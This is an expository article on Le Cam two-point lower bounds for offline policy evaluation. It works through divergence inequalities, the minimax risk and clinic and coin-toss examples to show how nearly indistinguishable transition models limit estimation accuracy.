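# Le Cam lower bounds for offline policy evaluation: how nearly indistinguishable transition models limit accuracy

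## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Offline policy evaluation (OPE), or off-policy evaluation, means estimating how well a decision rule would perform using only records of what happened under another rule. For example, a hospital may want to know how well a proposed treatment plan would work, but have only the records of patients whom its doctors treated differently. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives this example and another, in which traders backtest a strategy before using it. In both cases, testing the new rule directly is costly or dangerous.

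A Le Cam lower bound, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, is a proof that no estimation method can reduce the error below a certain size with a given amount of data. The proof constructs two possible worlds that produce almost the same records but in which the policy being evaluated has different values. Following the proof requires a model of sequential decisions, a precise definition of "no method can do better", and a way to measure how similar two sources of data are.

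### Markov decision processes, policies and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a transition kernel, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition kernel $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate payoff. An instance is one fully specified MDP. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

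Suppose a clinic sees each patient once a month, and each patient is either ill or well. Ill patients get either a standard drug, which brings recovery by the next month with probability 0.3, or an intensive course, which does so with probability 0.5. Well patients get only a check-up and stay well. The reward is 1 for each month a patient is well and 0 for each month the patient is ill, and every patient starts ill. The doctors gave the intensive course to one ill patient in five, at random. This rule is the behaviour policy $\mu$, which produced the logged data. The doctors are now considering giving the intensive course to every ill patient, which is the target policy $\pi$.

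The finite-horizon value of a policy is the expected total reward over $H$ steps:

$$v^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big].$$

The target policy earns an average of 0 in the first month, 0.5 in the second and 0.75 in the third, so its value over three months is 1.25. The behaviour policy's value is about 0.90. For problems with no natural end, theorists use the discounted value $\mathbb E_\pi[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target policy's discounted value is about 8.2. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 10, roughly corresponds to $H$, and people often convert results by swapping the two. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this does not always work, because some proof techniques for the discounted case do not carry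 over directly.

Value also has a version for each starting point. The value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ onward, starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. The Q-function fixes the first action too:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s').$$

In the clinic, a patient who gets the standard drug in month one and then follows the target policy can expect $0.3\times 2+0.7\times 0.5=0.95$ healthy months, compared with 1.25 with the intensive course from the start.

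A policy's occupancy at step $t$ is the probability $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$, and its value is the sum of these probabilities times the rewards. The discounted version weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and multiplies by $1-\gamma$ so that the total occupancy is 1. Over the three months, the target policy gives the average patient 1.75 intensive courses, compared with 0.42 under the behaviour policy. The records therefore contain the treatment that matters, but only about a quarter as often as records made under the target policy would.

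### What the data contain and what an estimator may use

The dataset $D$ consists of $N$ transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$, each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. If the clinic followed $K$ patients for $H$ months each, then $N=KH$. The analyst knows the possible states and actions, the target policy and the horizon, and in most treatments the starting distribution, but not the transition kernel. Yin and colleagues also do not assume that the analyst knows a formula for the behaviour policy. Rewards may be unknown as well, but a lower-bound proof can assume they are known. This makes the theorem stronger, because it shows that estimators fail even with the extra information.

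An estimator $\hat v$ is any rule that maps a dataset to a number, even if it is slow to compute, biased or randomized. The estimate is random because the data are random, and its distribution depends on the data law, which is the probability distribution of the whole logged dataset under a given instance and behaviour policy.

The average of the recorded outcomes settles near 0.90, which is the value of the clinic's existing policy rather than the target policy. Importance sampling, a classical method, corrects for this by weighting each patient's record by how much likelier its actions are under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. Each intensive course multiplies the weight by $1/0.2=5$. A patient who stayed ill for three months on intensive courses therefore has a weight of 125, and one who ever got the standard drug has a weight of zero. The weighted average is right in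 expectation, but its variance can grow exponentially with the horizon.

The plug-in estimator fits a transition model by setting $\hat p(s'|s,a)$ to the fraction of recorded visits to $(s,a)$ that led to $s'$, and estimates rewards by their averages. It then computes the target policy's value in the fitted model.

If 46 of 100 recorded intensive courses ended in recovery, the plug-in estimate is $0.46+(1-0.54^2)\approx 1.17$, which is 0.08 below the true value of 1.25. The estimate doesn't use months on the standard drug. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, Yin and colleagues give the squared error of importance sampling as order $\exp(H)/K$ and that of the plug-in estimator as order $H^2\tau_s\tau_a/K$, where $\tau_s$ and $\tau_a$ are the largest ratios of the target policy's state visits and action probabilities to the behaviour policy's (about 1.5 and 5 in the clinic). In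 large samples, the plug-in estimator can beat the plain average even when the two policies are the same, because it reuses each observed transition for every patient who passes through that state.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the minimax risk

Both of those error rates are upper bounds, which limit how much a given method can err but leave open whether another method could do better. A lower bound limits the possible improvement by showing that every method errs by at least a certain amount on some instance.

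Ren and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound on the error for the same problem. They assume that the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1 and that every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction $d_m$ of the data, a simple measure of coverage. Given $K$ episodes, with $K$ somewhat larger than $1/d_m$, the plug-in estimator's error is at most about $1/\sqrt{Kd_m}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. For the lower bound, they construct a pair of MDPs such that any estimator has error above $c_0/\sqrt{Kd_m}$ with probability above one quarter on at least one of the two, where $c_0$ is a fixed constant. So halving the error takes about four times as many episodes, and no new algorithm can improve that rate under these assumptions.

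The words "on some instance" are unavoidable. An estimator that ignores the data and always answers 1.25 is perfect for the clinic above and useless elsewhere. To rule out credit for lucky guesses, statisticians judge an estimator over a whole class $\mathcal M$ of instances by its worst performance there. The minimax risk is the worst-case error of the best possible estimator:

$$R_N(\mathcal M)=\inf_{\hat v}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_M\big|\hat v(D)-v(M)\big|.$$

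Here $v(M)$ is the target policy's value in instance $M$, and $\mathbb E_M$ averages over datasets that $M$ generates. In words: the smallest, over all estimators, of the largest, over all instances in the class, of the expected absolute error. (Infimum and supremum are the careful versions of minimum and maximum, for cases where no single estimator or instance attains the extreme.)

The order of the two operations matters. We first choose an estimator without knowing the instance, then take the worst instance for that estimator. If the order were reversed, the estimator could depend on the instance, so it would output the known value $v(M)$ and the whole expression would be zero. OPE is hard only because we must choose one estimator for every instance that might be true.

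Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, divide the problem of finding the minimax risk into proving an upper bound and a lower bound. To prove an upper bound, it is enough to bound the error of one estimator on every instance. A lower bound requires showing that every estimator does badly on some instance, which may depend on the estimator. The two bounds rarely match exactly, so theorists usually settle for the minimax rate, which determines the risk up to a constant factor.

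Some papers use squared error, and others, such as Ren and colleagues' paper, bound the probability of a large error. A lower bound on this probability also gives one on the expected error. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability at least one quarter, its expected size is at least $t/4$.

One can object that worst-case error is too pessimistic a standard. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of an estimator with a higher peak error than another but a lower average error, and accept both ways of ranking them. Averaging requires a prior, a probability distribution over instances, and critics call the choice of prior arbitrary. The choice doesn't affect the validity of a lower bound, because the worst-case error is never less than an average, so the minimax risk is at least the best achievable average error under any prior. A proof can therefore use whatever prior is convenient. Le Cam's two-point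 method uses one that puts all the weight on just two instances.

### Three measures of closeness

An estimator's unavoidable error on two instances depends on how similar their data are. Suppose the clinic is unsure whether the intensive course cures with probability 0.5 or 0.6. The target policy is worth 1.25 healthy months in the first case and 1.44 in the second. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of one patient's outcome in the first and second cases, respectively.

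Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. In the example, "recovers" has probability 0.5 under one distribution and 0.6 under the other, so TV is 0.1.

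The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-likelihood ratio,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

with natural logarithms. Here it equals $0.5\log(0.5/0.6)+0.5\log(0.5/0.4)\approx 0.0204$. KL is not symmetric, and it can be infinite for distributions that are close in TV. If a side effect has probability 0.01 under $P$ and is impossible under $Q$, TV is only 0.01, yet $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite, because a single occurrence settles the matter. What makes up for these defects is that KL adds up over successive observations: a hundred independent patients give a hundred times 0.0204. TV has no such rule, and computing it for a large dataset is typically hard.

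The chi-square divergence is the expected squared relative difference,

$$\chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\Big(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\Big)^2,$$

which comes to $0.1^2/(0.6\times 0.4)\approx 0.0417$ in the example. It contains no logarithm, and that makes it the easiest of the three to work out for a small change in probabilities. It also controls KL, through $\mathrm{KL}\le\log(1+\chi^2)\le\chi^2$.

In a typical proof one computes KL or chi-square but needs a statement about TV, since TV says directly how differently any event, and so any rule based on the data, can behave in the two cases. Pinsker's inequality makes the conversion:

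$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

For one patient it gives 0.101, against a true value of 0.1, and no smaller constant than ½ would be valid in general. But its right-hand side keeps growing with KL while TV cannot exceed 1. Once KL passes 2, the inequality is true and empty. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality of 1978 avoids this:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}.$$

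Its right-hand side stays below 1 for every finite KL. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) shows that this bound is at most $\sqrt2$ times Pinsker's. The two bounds cross at a KL of about 1.6, a threshold that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also gives. The bounds on TV for the clinic's two cases are as follows.

| Independent patients on the intensive course | Total KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
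|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.101 | 0.142 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.714 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 2.04 | above 1 (empty) | 0.933 |
| 200 | 4.08 | above 1 (empty) | 0.992 |

Pinsker's inequality is the better tool when the data are weak evidence and a constant probability of error is enough for the proof. Bretagnolle–Huber matters when the proof must bound how much data high confidence requires. Canonne works through this for a fair coin and a slightly biased one, and the clinic's problem is the same with recoveries in place of heads. Suppose a rule picks the wrong case with probability at most $\delta$, whichever case is true. The event "the rule picks 0.6" then has probability at most $\delta$ in one case and at least $1-\delta$ in the other, so TV must be at least $1-2\delta$. For $\delta$ of one in a million, Pinsker's inequality shows only that the clinic needs at least 98 patients, and a smaller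 $\delta$ would not raise that figure. Bretagnolle–Huber shows that the clinic needs at least 609, and this bound grows like $\log(1/\delta)$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

Many proofs use a weaker but more convenient form, $1-\mathrm{TV}\ge\tfrac12e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the constant ½ to $e^{-1/e}\approx 0.69$. The improved bound is tighter than the square-root form when KL is large but looser when KL is near zero. For identical distributions, it guarantees only that TV is at most about 0.31.

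## From two similar models to an unavoidable error

Take two instances $M$ and $M'$ that differ only in their transition kernels, $p$ and $p'$. The target policy is worth $v$ in $M$ and $v'$ in $M'$, so the value gap is $\Delta=|v-v'|$. The same behaviour policy logs $N$ transitions in either case. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the two data laws, so that $P(D)$ is the probability of obtaining the entire dataset $D$ when $M$ is true. Le Cam's two-point bound holds for every estimator $\hat v$:

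$$\max\Big\{\mathbb E_M|\hat v(D)-v|,\ \mathbb E_{M'}|\hat v(D)-v'|\Big\}\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,P')\big).$$

When the two data laws are identical, TV is 0 and the lower bound on the error is half the gap, which an estimator achieves by always returning the midpoint of the two values. When TV is 1, an estimator can identify the true instance from the data, so the lower bound is 0. A useful pair therefore needs a large gap in value and a small TV.

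### The proof, line by line

Start with a single dataset $D$. The estimate $\hat v(D)$ is one number, and by the triangle inequality its distances to $v$ and $v'$ add up to at least the distance between them:

$$|\hat v(D)-v|+|\hat v(D)-v'|\ \ge\ \Delta.$$

Now add the two expected errors. (For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.) Each dataset contributes its error under $M$ with weight $P(D)$ and its error under $M'$ with weight $P'(D)$. Replacing both weights by the smaller one can only reduce the total, and the triangle inequality then applies to each dataset:

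$$\sum_D\Big[P(D)\,|\hat v(D)-v|+P'(D)\,|\hat v(D)-v'|\Big]\ \ge\ \Delta\sum_D\min\{P(D),P'(D)\}.$$

The sum on the right is the overlap of the two data distributions. Since $\min\{a,b\}=\tfrac12(a+b-|a-b|)$ and each distribution sums to 1, the overlap equals $1-\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$. So the two expected errors add up to at least $\Delta(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,P'))$, and the larger is at least $\tfrac{\Delta}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,P'))$.

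The same lower bound holds for the minimax risk over any class $\mathcal M$ containing both instances, because an estimator's worst-case risk over the class is at least as large as its worst-case risk over those two instances.

The bound holds even if the estimator is given full descriptions of both $M$ and $M'$, but not which one produced the data. It also holds for biased estimators, a point Duan and Wang (2020) make about their own lower bound in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*. This matters because many good OPE methods have some bias, while the Cramér–Rao bound, another classical limit on accuracy, covers only unbiased estimators in its basic form.

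The clinic's two possible cure rates, 0.5 and 0.6, lead to values that differ by 0.19 healthy months. For 50 patients, Pinsker's inequality gave a TV of at most 0.714. Every estimator therefore has an expected error of at least $0.095\times0.286\approx0.027$ healthy months in at least one of the two cases.

### Squared error and the chance of a large error

For squared error, only the first step changes. The sum $(x-v)^2+(x-v')^2$ is smallest at the midpoint, where it equals $\Delta^2/2$, so the worse expected squared error is at least

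$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

In *Le Cam's two-point method*, Yanjun Han (2021) states the result for a general loss. The lower bound is half the smallest total loss that a single answer can incur on the two instances, multiplied by $1-\mathrm{TV}$. For squared error, squaring the absolute-error bound also gives a valid lower bound, but a weaker one, with $(1-\mathrm{TV})^2$ in place of $1-\mathrm{TV}$.

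The probability version needs a slightly different argument. Let $A$ be the set of datasets on which the estimate misses $v$ by at least $\Delta/2$. On every other dataset the estimate is closer than $\Delta/2$ to $v$, so it misses $v'$ by more than $\Delta/2$. The probabilities of a large miss in the two instances therefore add up to at least

$$P(A)+P'(A^c)=1-\big[P'(A)-P(A)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV},$$

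where $A^c$ is the complement of $A$. On at least one instance, then, the error is at least $\Delta/2$ with probability at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$.

Multiplying this probability by $\Delta/2$ bounds the expected error below by $(\Delta/4)(1-\mathrm{TV})$, half the bound from the direct proof. Kandasamy, Jia and Yang (2024) derive their theorem this way in *Le Cam's Method*, so its constant is half the one above. Both versions of "Le Cam's lemma" appear in textbooks and papers.

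An estimator's expected error may not show how often it is badly wrong. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (Ma, Verchand and Samworth, 2024) illustrates this with the problem of estimating a mean from $n$ observations whose variance is at most $\sigma^2$. The sample mean attains the minimax expected squared error, $\sigma^2/n$. Yet for any small $\delta$ there is a distribution on which its squared error exceeds $\sigma^2/(en\delta)$ with probability at least $\delta$. The median-of-means estimator, which averages the data in groups and takes the median of the averages, keeps its squared error below a constant times $\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta=0.001$, $1/(e\delta)$ is about 368 and $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 7.

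Ma and colleagues restate the two-point method to prove lower bounds at a chosen confidence level $1-\delta$. If $\mathrm{TV}<1-2\delta$, no estimator can keep its error below $\Delta/2$ with probability $1-\delta$ on both instances. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, this condition holds whenever the KL divergence between the data laws is below $\log\frac{1}{4\delta(1-\delta)}$. With 100 patients on the intensive course, the total KL is 2.04, which is low enough for $\delta=0.03$. So no method can guarantee the clinic an error below 0.095 healthy months with 97% confidence in both cases. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) extends the high-probability version to interactive problems, in which the learner's choices affect which data it receives.

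### The same argument as a test

Many presentations of the bound begin by turning any estimator into a hypothesis test that declares $M$ when the estimate is nearer to $v$ and $M'$ when it is nearer to $v'$. This test is wrong only if the estimate is at least $\Delta/2$ from the true value. If the estimator rarely missed by that much on either instance, the test would rarely be wrong on either, but TV limits how accurate such a test can be.

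Krishnamurthy (2017) proves the limit in *Minimax Theory*. A deterministic test is defined by the set $A$ of datasets on which it declares $M'$. Its two error probabilities add up to $P(A)+P'(A^c)=1-[P'(A)-P(A)]$. The maximum of the bracket over all $A$ is TV by definition, so the smallest possible sum of errors is $1-\mathrm{TV}$. Randomizing the test cannot lower this sum, because a randomized test is an average of deterministic ones.

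The test that minimizes the sum of errors chooses whichever instance makes the observed data more probable. Kandasamy and colleagues prove this as a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each dataset $D$, choosing $M'$ adds $P(D)$ to the sum and choosing $M$ adds $P'(D)$, so the best test makes the choice that adds less.

The link between testing and estimation goes back to Le Cam's *Convergence of Estimates Under Dimensionality Restrictions* (1973), which compared how close two parameters can be before tests fail to separate them with how fast estimators converge. The two rates essentially agree in the usual parametric examples. Le Cam showed that they can differ in general, and gave conditions on the dimension of the parameter set under which they match. The lower bound relies only on the fact that estimation is hard whenever some pair is hard to test, which always holds. The converse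 can fail because an estimator may have to choose among very many instances, even when each pair of them is easy to tell apart.

Yu (1997), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, compared Le Cam's method with two that use many instances at once, named after Patrice Assouad and Robert Fano. The blog post *paper a (long time period)* reproduces Yu's statement of Le Cam's lemma, which has the same constant as the direct proof and also allows a mixture of instances on each side. Krishnamurthy notes that two-point bounds give tight rates mainly for one-dimensional problems and do poorly in high dimensions. OPE is a favourable case because its target is a single number, even though the transition kernel may have thousands of unknown entries.

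### A hundred tosses of a coin

A coin is about the smallest possible OPE problem. There is one action, each toss leads to heads or tails, heads pays 1, and the value of a one-toss policy is the coin's bias, meaning its probability of heads. Suppose the bias is either 0.50 or 0.55 and the data are 100 tosses. The KL divergence per toss is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.50}{0.55}+0.5\log\frac{0.50}{0.45}\approx0.0050,$$

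which adds up to about 0.50 over 100 tosses. Pinsker's inequality then bounds TV by $\sqrt{0.50/2}\approx0.50$. With $\Delta=0.05$, the worse expected error is at least $0.025\times0.50\approx0.0125$.

The obvious estimator, the fraction of heads, has an expected error of about 0.04 for either coin, roughly three times the lower bound. Part of the gap comes from Pinsker's inequality and part from the choice of coins, as the table shows by comparing a fair coin with several alternatives.

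| Bias of the other coin | Pinsker's bound on TV | Error floor from Pinsker | Actual TV | Error floor from actual TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.510 | 0.10 | 0.0045 | 0.08 | 0.0046 |
| 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.0094 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| 0.550 | 0.50 | 0.0125 | 0.38 | 0.0154 |
| 0.575 | 0.75 | 0.0092 | 0.55 | 0.0169 |
| 0.600 | above 1 | none | 0.69 | 0.0157 |

Confusing the two coins causes little error when their biases are very close, and the tosses make confusion unlikely when the biases are far apart. The bias of 0.55 is about the best choice for a proof that uses Pinsker's inequality, and using exact TV values instead raises the best lower bound only to about 0.017.

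The rest of the discrepancy comes from using only two instances. An estimator that only has to choose between biases of 0.50 and 0.55 can answer 0.55 if there are at least 53 heads and 0.50 otherwise. It is wrong about 31% of the time with either coin, and each mistake is an error of 0.05, so its expected error is about 0.0154, which equals the lower bound from the actual TV. The bound is therefore essentially exact for the two-coin problem, but the fraction of heads has to work as an estimate for every bias between 0 and 1, which is harder.

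Losses of this size are typical. For a single normal observation with variance $\sigma^2$, Yanjun Han finds that the best pair gives a lower bound of $0.332\sigma^2$ on the squared error, while using the observation itself as the estimate has risk $\sigma^2$. Looser steps in the proof widen the gap. For the mean of $n$ variables between 0 and 1, Kandasamy and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\log2/(128n)$ on the squared error, about 46 times smaller than their upper bound of $1/(4n)$ for the sample mean. Both bounds still fall as $1/n$, which is enough to establish the minimax rate.

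The constants matter when a lower bound is used to calculate a sample size. With the best gap for $N$ tosses, the Pinsker floor is about $1/(8\sqrt N)$, while the fraction of heads has an expected error of about $0.4/\sqrt N$ when the coin is fair. For an expected error of 0.01, the floor implies at least 156 tosses, but estimating with the fraction of heads takes about 1,600.

### A version that uses the likelihood ratio

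Duan and Wang prove that two instances are hard to tell apart by using the likelihood ratio $P'(D)/P(D)$ instead of bounding TV through KL. This ratio compares how probable the observed data are under the two kernels. Their Lemma C.1 assumes that the ratio is at least ½ with probability at least ½ when $M$ is true, and that the value gap satisfies $|v-v'|\ge\rho+\rho'$ for some nonnegative $\rho$ and $\rho'$. Then any estimator either misses $v$ by at least $\rho$ with probability at least 1/6 when $M$ is true, or misses $v'$ by at least $\rho'$ with probability at least 1/6 when $M'$ is true.

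The proof is by contradiction. Suppose neither outcome holds for some estimator. Then its estimate is within $\rho$ of $v$ with probability above 5/6 under $M$, and within $\rho'$ of $v'$ with probability above 5/6 under $M'$.

1. No estimate can be within $\rho$ of $v$ and within $\rho'$ of $v'$ at once, because the values are too far apart. So under $M'$ the estimate lands within $\rho$ of $v$ with probability below 1/6.
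2. Let $E$ be the set of datasets on which the estimate is within $\rho$ of $v$ and the likelihood ratio is at least ½. Under $M$, these two things happen with probability above 5/6 and at least ½ respectively, so $P(E)>\tfrac56+\tfrac12-1=\tfrac13$.
3. Every dataset in $E$ is at least half as probable under $M'$ as under $M$. Hence $P'(E)\ge\tfrac12P(E)>\tfrac16$.
4. But on all of $E$ the estimate is within $\rho$ of $v$, and step 1 put the probability of that under $M'$ below 1/6. This is the contradiction.

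The number 1/6 comes from a general formula. Following a textbook by Alexandre Tsybakov, Fang Han proves in *Minimax Lower Bounds* (2016) that if the ratio is at least $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error probability is at least $\tau(1-\alpha)/(1+\tau)$. Setting $\tau=\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives 1/6.

The TV argument gives a slightly weaker bound from the same condition. A ratio of at least ½ on half of $P$'s probability guarantees an overlap of only ¼, so TV could be as large as ¾, and the probability version would give 1/8 instead of 1/6. The constant 1/6 is the best that the condition allows. Suppose a set of datasets has probability ½ under $P$ and ¼ under $P'$, with each dataset half as likely under $P'$ as under $P$, and $P'$ puts the rest of its weight where $P$ has none. An estimator that answers $v'$ a third of the time and $v$ otherwise on these shared datasets, and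 answers correctly on all others, has an error probability of exactly 1/6 on both instances.

With the two coins, the ratio is at least ½ whenever 100 tosses give 50 heads or more, which happens with probability 0.54 for a fair coin. The lemma therefore applies, and any estimator has an error of at least 0.025 with probability at least 1/6 on one of the coins. Pinsker's inequality gives a stronger bound here, raising that probability to at least ¼. The lemma is useful because a proof only has to show that the ratio is unlikely to be very small, and for logged transitions the logarithm of the ratio is a sum that standard concentration inequalities can control. The lemma also lets the gap be split unevenly between $\rho$ and $\rho'$, which Duan and Wang need because the error in their final theorem depends on which instance is true.

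### What the worst case refers to

The bound applies to the larger of an estimator's errors on the two models, but does not identify which model has the larger error. Always answering 0.50, for example, is exactly right for the fair coin and off by 0.05 for the biased one, while always answering 0.55 reverses the errors. The choice of estimator can shift error from one model to the other but cannot make both errors small. An analyst therefore cannot infer from the existence of a hard pair whether the chosen estimator does badly on the true MDP.

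The lower bound also doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong. It applies to the expected error, which is an average over all the datasets an instance might have produced, and some of those datasets lead to excellent estimates. For example, if 100 tosses of a fair coin give 50 heads, the fraction of heads is exactly right. Judging a particular estimate requires a confidence bound, such as the one Duan and Wang compute from the logged data for their own estimator. This gives an upper limit on the error, which a hospital could act on.

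The pair of instances may also change with $N$, because the minimax risk $R_N(\mathcal M)$ is a separate quantity for each $N$. Any pair in the class gives a lower bound on $R_{100}$, and a different pair can be used for $R_{10{,}000}$. A fixed pair would give a useless bound at large $N$. After 10,000 tosses, biases of 0.50 and 0.55 are almost perfectly distinguishable, and the floor they give is below one ten-millionth. Biases of 0.50 and 0.505 bring the total KL back to about 0.50 and give a floor of 0.00125, a tenth of the earlier floor at 100 tosses. The theorem therefore describes how finely $N$ tosses can resolve the whole range of biases, not a single coin whose bias remains hard to estimate at every sample size.

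The pair may even depend on the estimator. Yanjun Han chooses the pair this way for the multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and sees only that option's reward. In the first instance, one option is slightly better than the others. Over $T$ rounds, some other option must get at most $T/(K-1)$ picks on average, and the second instance makes that option the best. Two instances are enough to prove the correct dependence on $K$, although the same two would not work for every learner.

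Most of the difficulty is in finding a good pair. Yanjun Han treats this as an optimization problem, maximizing the gap in the target quantity while keeping the KL divergence per observation to at most a constant over $n$. The achievable gap can depend heavily on which distribution the pair is built around. In Han's example the target is the entropy of a distribution over $k$ outcomes, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. If one distribution is uniform and the other alternately raises and lowers its probabilities by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the entropies differ by only about $\varepsilon^2$ and the KL divergence is also about $\varepsilon^2$, so the lower bound on the absolute error is of order $1/n$. If the first distribution instead puts half its probability on one outcome, and the second moves a share of order $\varepsilon$ onto that outcome from the rest, the entropies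 differ by about $\varepsilon\log k$ while the KL divergence is still of order $\varepsilon^2$, which raises the lower bound to order $\log k/\sqrt n$.

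## When close transition probabilities give indistinguishable datasets

The two-point bound depends on $\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$, the distance between the probability distributions of two whole datasets. A hard pair is constructed by choosing the kernels $p$ and $p'$, which are naturally compared at one state-action pair at a time. The per-step TV at $(s,a)$ is the distance between $p(\cdot|s,a)$ and $p'(\cdot|s,a)$, the distributions of a single next state. The dataset TV can be large even when every per-step TV is small, because it covers all $N$ logged transitions together.

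Suppose a thousand independent patients get a treatment whose recovery probability is either 0.50 or 0.51. The per-step TV is 0.01. The KL divergence is about 0.0002 per patient and 0.20 in total, so by Pinsker's inequality the dataset TV is at most about 0.32 (the actual value is near 0.25). Now suppose instead that the treatment causes a side effect with probability either 0 or 0.01. The per-step TV is again 0.01. But if the true probability is 0.01, the chance of seeing no cases in a thousand patients is $0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004$, so the dataset TV is above 0.9999.

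A recovery is 1.02 times as likely under the second recovery rate as under the first, and a failure to recover is 0.98 times as likely, so one patient's outcome barely changes the odds between the two rates. But one case of the side effect rules out the kernel that gives it probability zero.

### What cancels in the likelihood ratio

Take a log of $K$ episodes with $H$ transitions each. Let $\rho$ be the starting distribution and $\mu_{k,h}$ the behaviour policy at step $h$ of episode $k$. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, write the probability of such a log as a product with one factor for each random event:

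$$P(D)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\rho(s_{k,1})\prod_{h=1}^{H}\mu_{k,h}(a_{k,h}\,|\,\text{past})\;p(s_{k,h+1}\,|\,s_{k,h},a_{k,h}).$$

Here "past" means everything in the log before the action. The formula for $P'(D)$ is the same, with $p'$ in place of $p$. The starting and policy factors therefore cancel in the ratio, which leaves the product that Duan and Wang use:

$$\frac{P'(D)}{P(D)}=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p'(s_i'|s_i,a_i)}{p(s_i'|s_i,a_i)}.$$

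Random rewards would add factors that also cancel, provided both instances have the same reward distribution.

The behaviour policy may adapt to past data. Suppose the clinic's doctors give the intensive course more often after a run of recoveries. Treatment patterns then differ on average between the two instances. But the doctors' rule depends only on the log, so for any particular log it gives each recorded action the same probability under both instances, and these probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) applies the same cancellation to algorithms that keep changing their policy and to episodes of random length.

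The cancellation fails if the doctors know the true cure rate and act on it, because their choices are then evidence about the kernel. If they act on something unrecorded that also affects recovery, such as how frail a patient looks, then $p(s'|s,a)$ no longer describes the recorded transitions. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2023) excludes this second case by assuming that treatment depends only on the observed state, as it does in trials that randomize every treatment decision.

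Because the policy factors cancel, the lower bound also covers estimators that know the behaviour policy exactly, including importance sampling with the correct weights.

### The chain rule for logged data

The behaviour policy still matters, because it determines which transitions the log contains. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(D)}{P'(D)}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(s_i'|s_i,a_i)}{p'(s_i'|s_i,a_i)}.$$

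The KL divergence between the data laws is the expectation of this sum when $M$ is true. Given the pair $(s_i,a_i)$ and everything before it, the next state comes from $p(\cdot|s_i,a_i)$. The expected value of term $i$ is then the KL divergence between the two next-state distributions at that pair. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of logged transitions that start from $(s,a)$. Grouping the terms by pair gives the chain rule:

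$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|P')=\sum_{s,a}\mathbb E_M[n(s,a)]\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,p'(\cdot|s,a)\big).$$

The expected counts are taken under $M$, the instance in the first position. Swapping the instances usually changes the value, but both values bound the dataset TV because TV is symmetric. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove the rule for kernels that can change from step to step. Their proof also allows the length of the log to depend on the data, because the decision to stop depends only on the log and so cancels, as the policy does.

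The two clinic instances differ only in the probability that the intensive course cures a patient, which is 0.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. A hundred patients followed for three months produce 300 transitions, but the patient gets the intensive course in only about 42 of them. The KL divergence is $42\times0.0204\approx0.86$, compared with 2.04 for a hundred independent patients who all get the intensive course. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV distance between the dataset distributions is at most 0.65, so every estimator has an expected error of at least $0.095\times0.35\approx0.033$ healthy months in at least one of the two instances.

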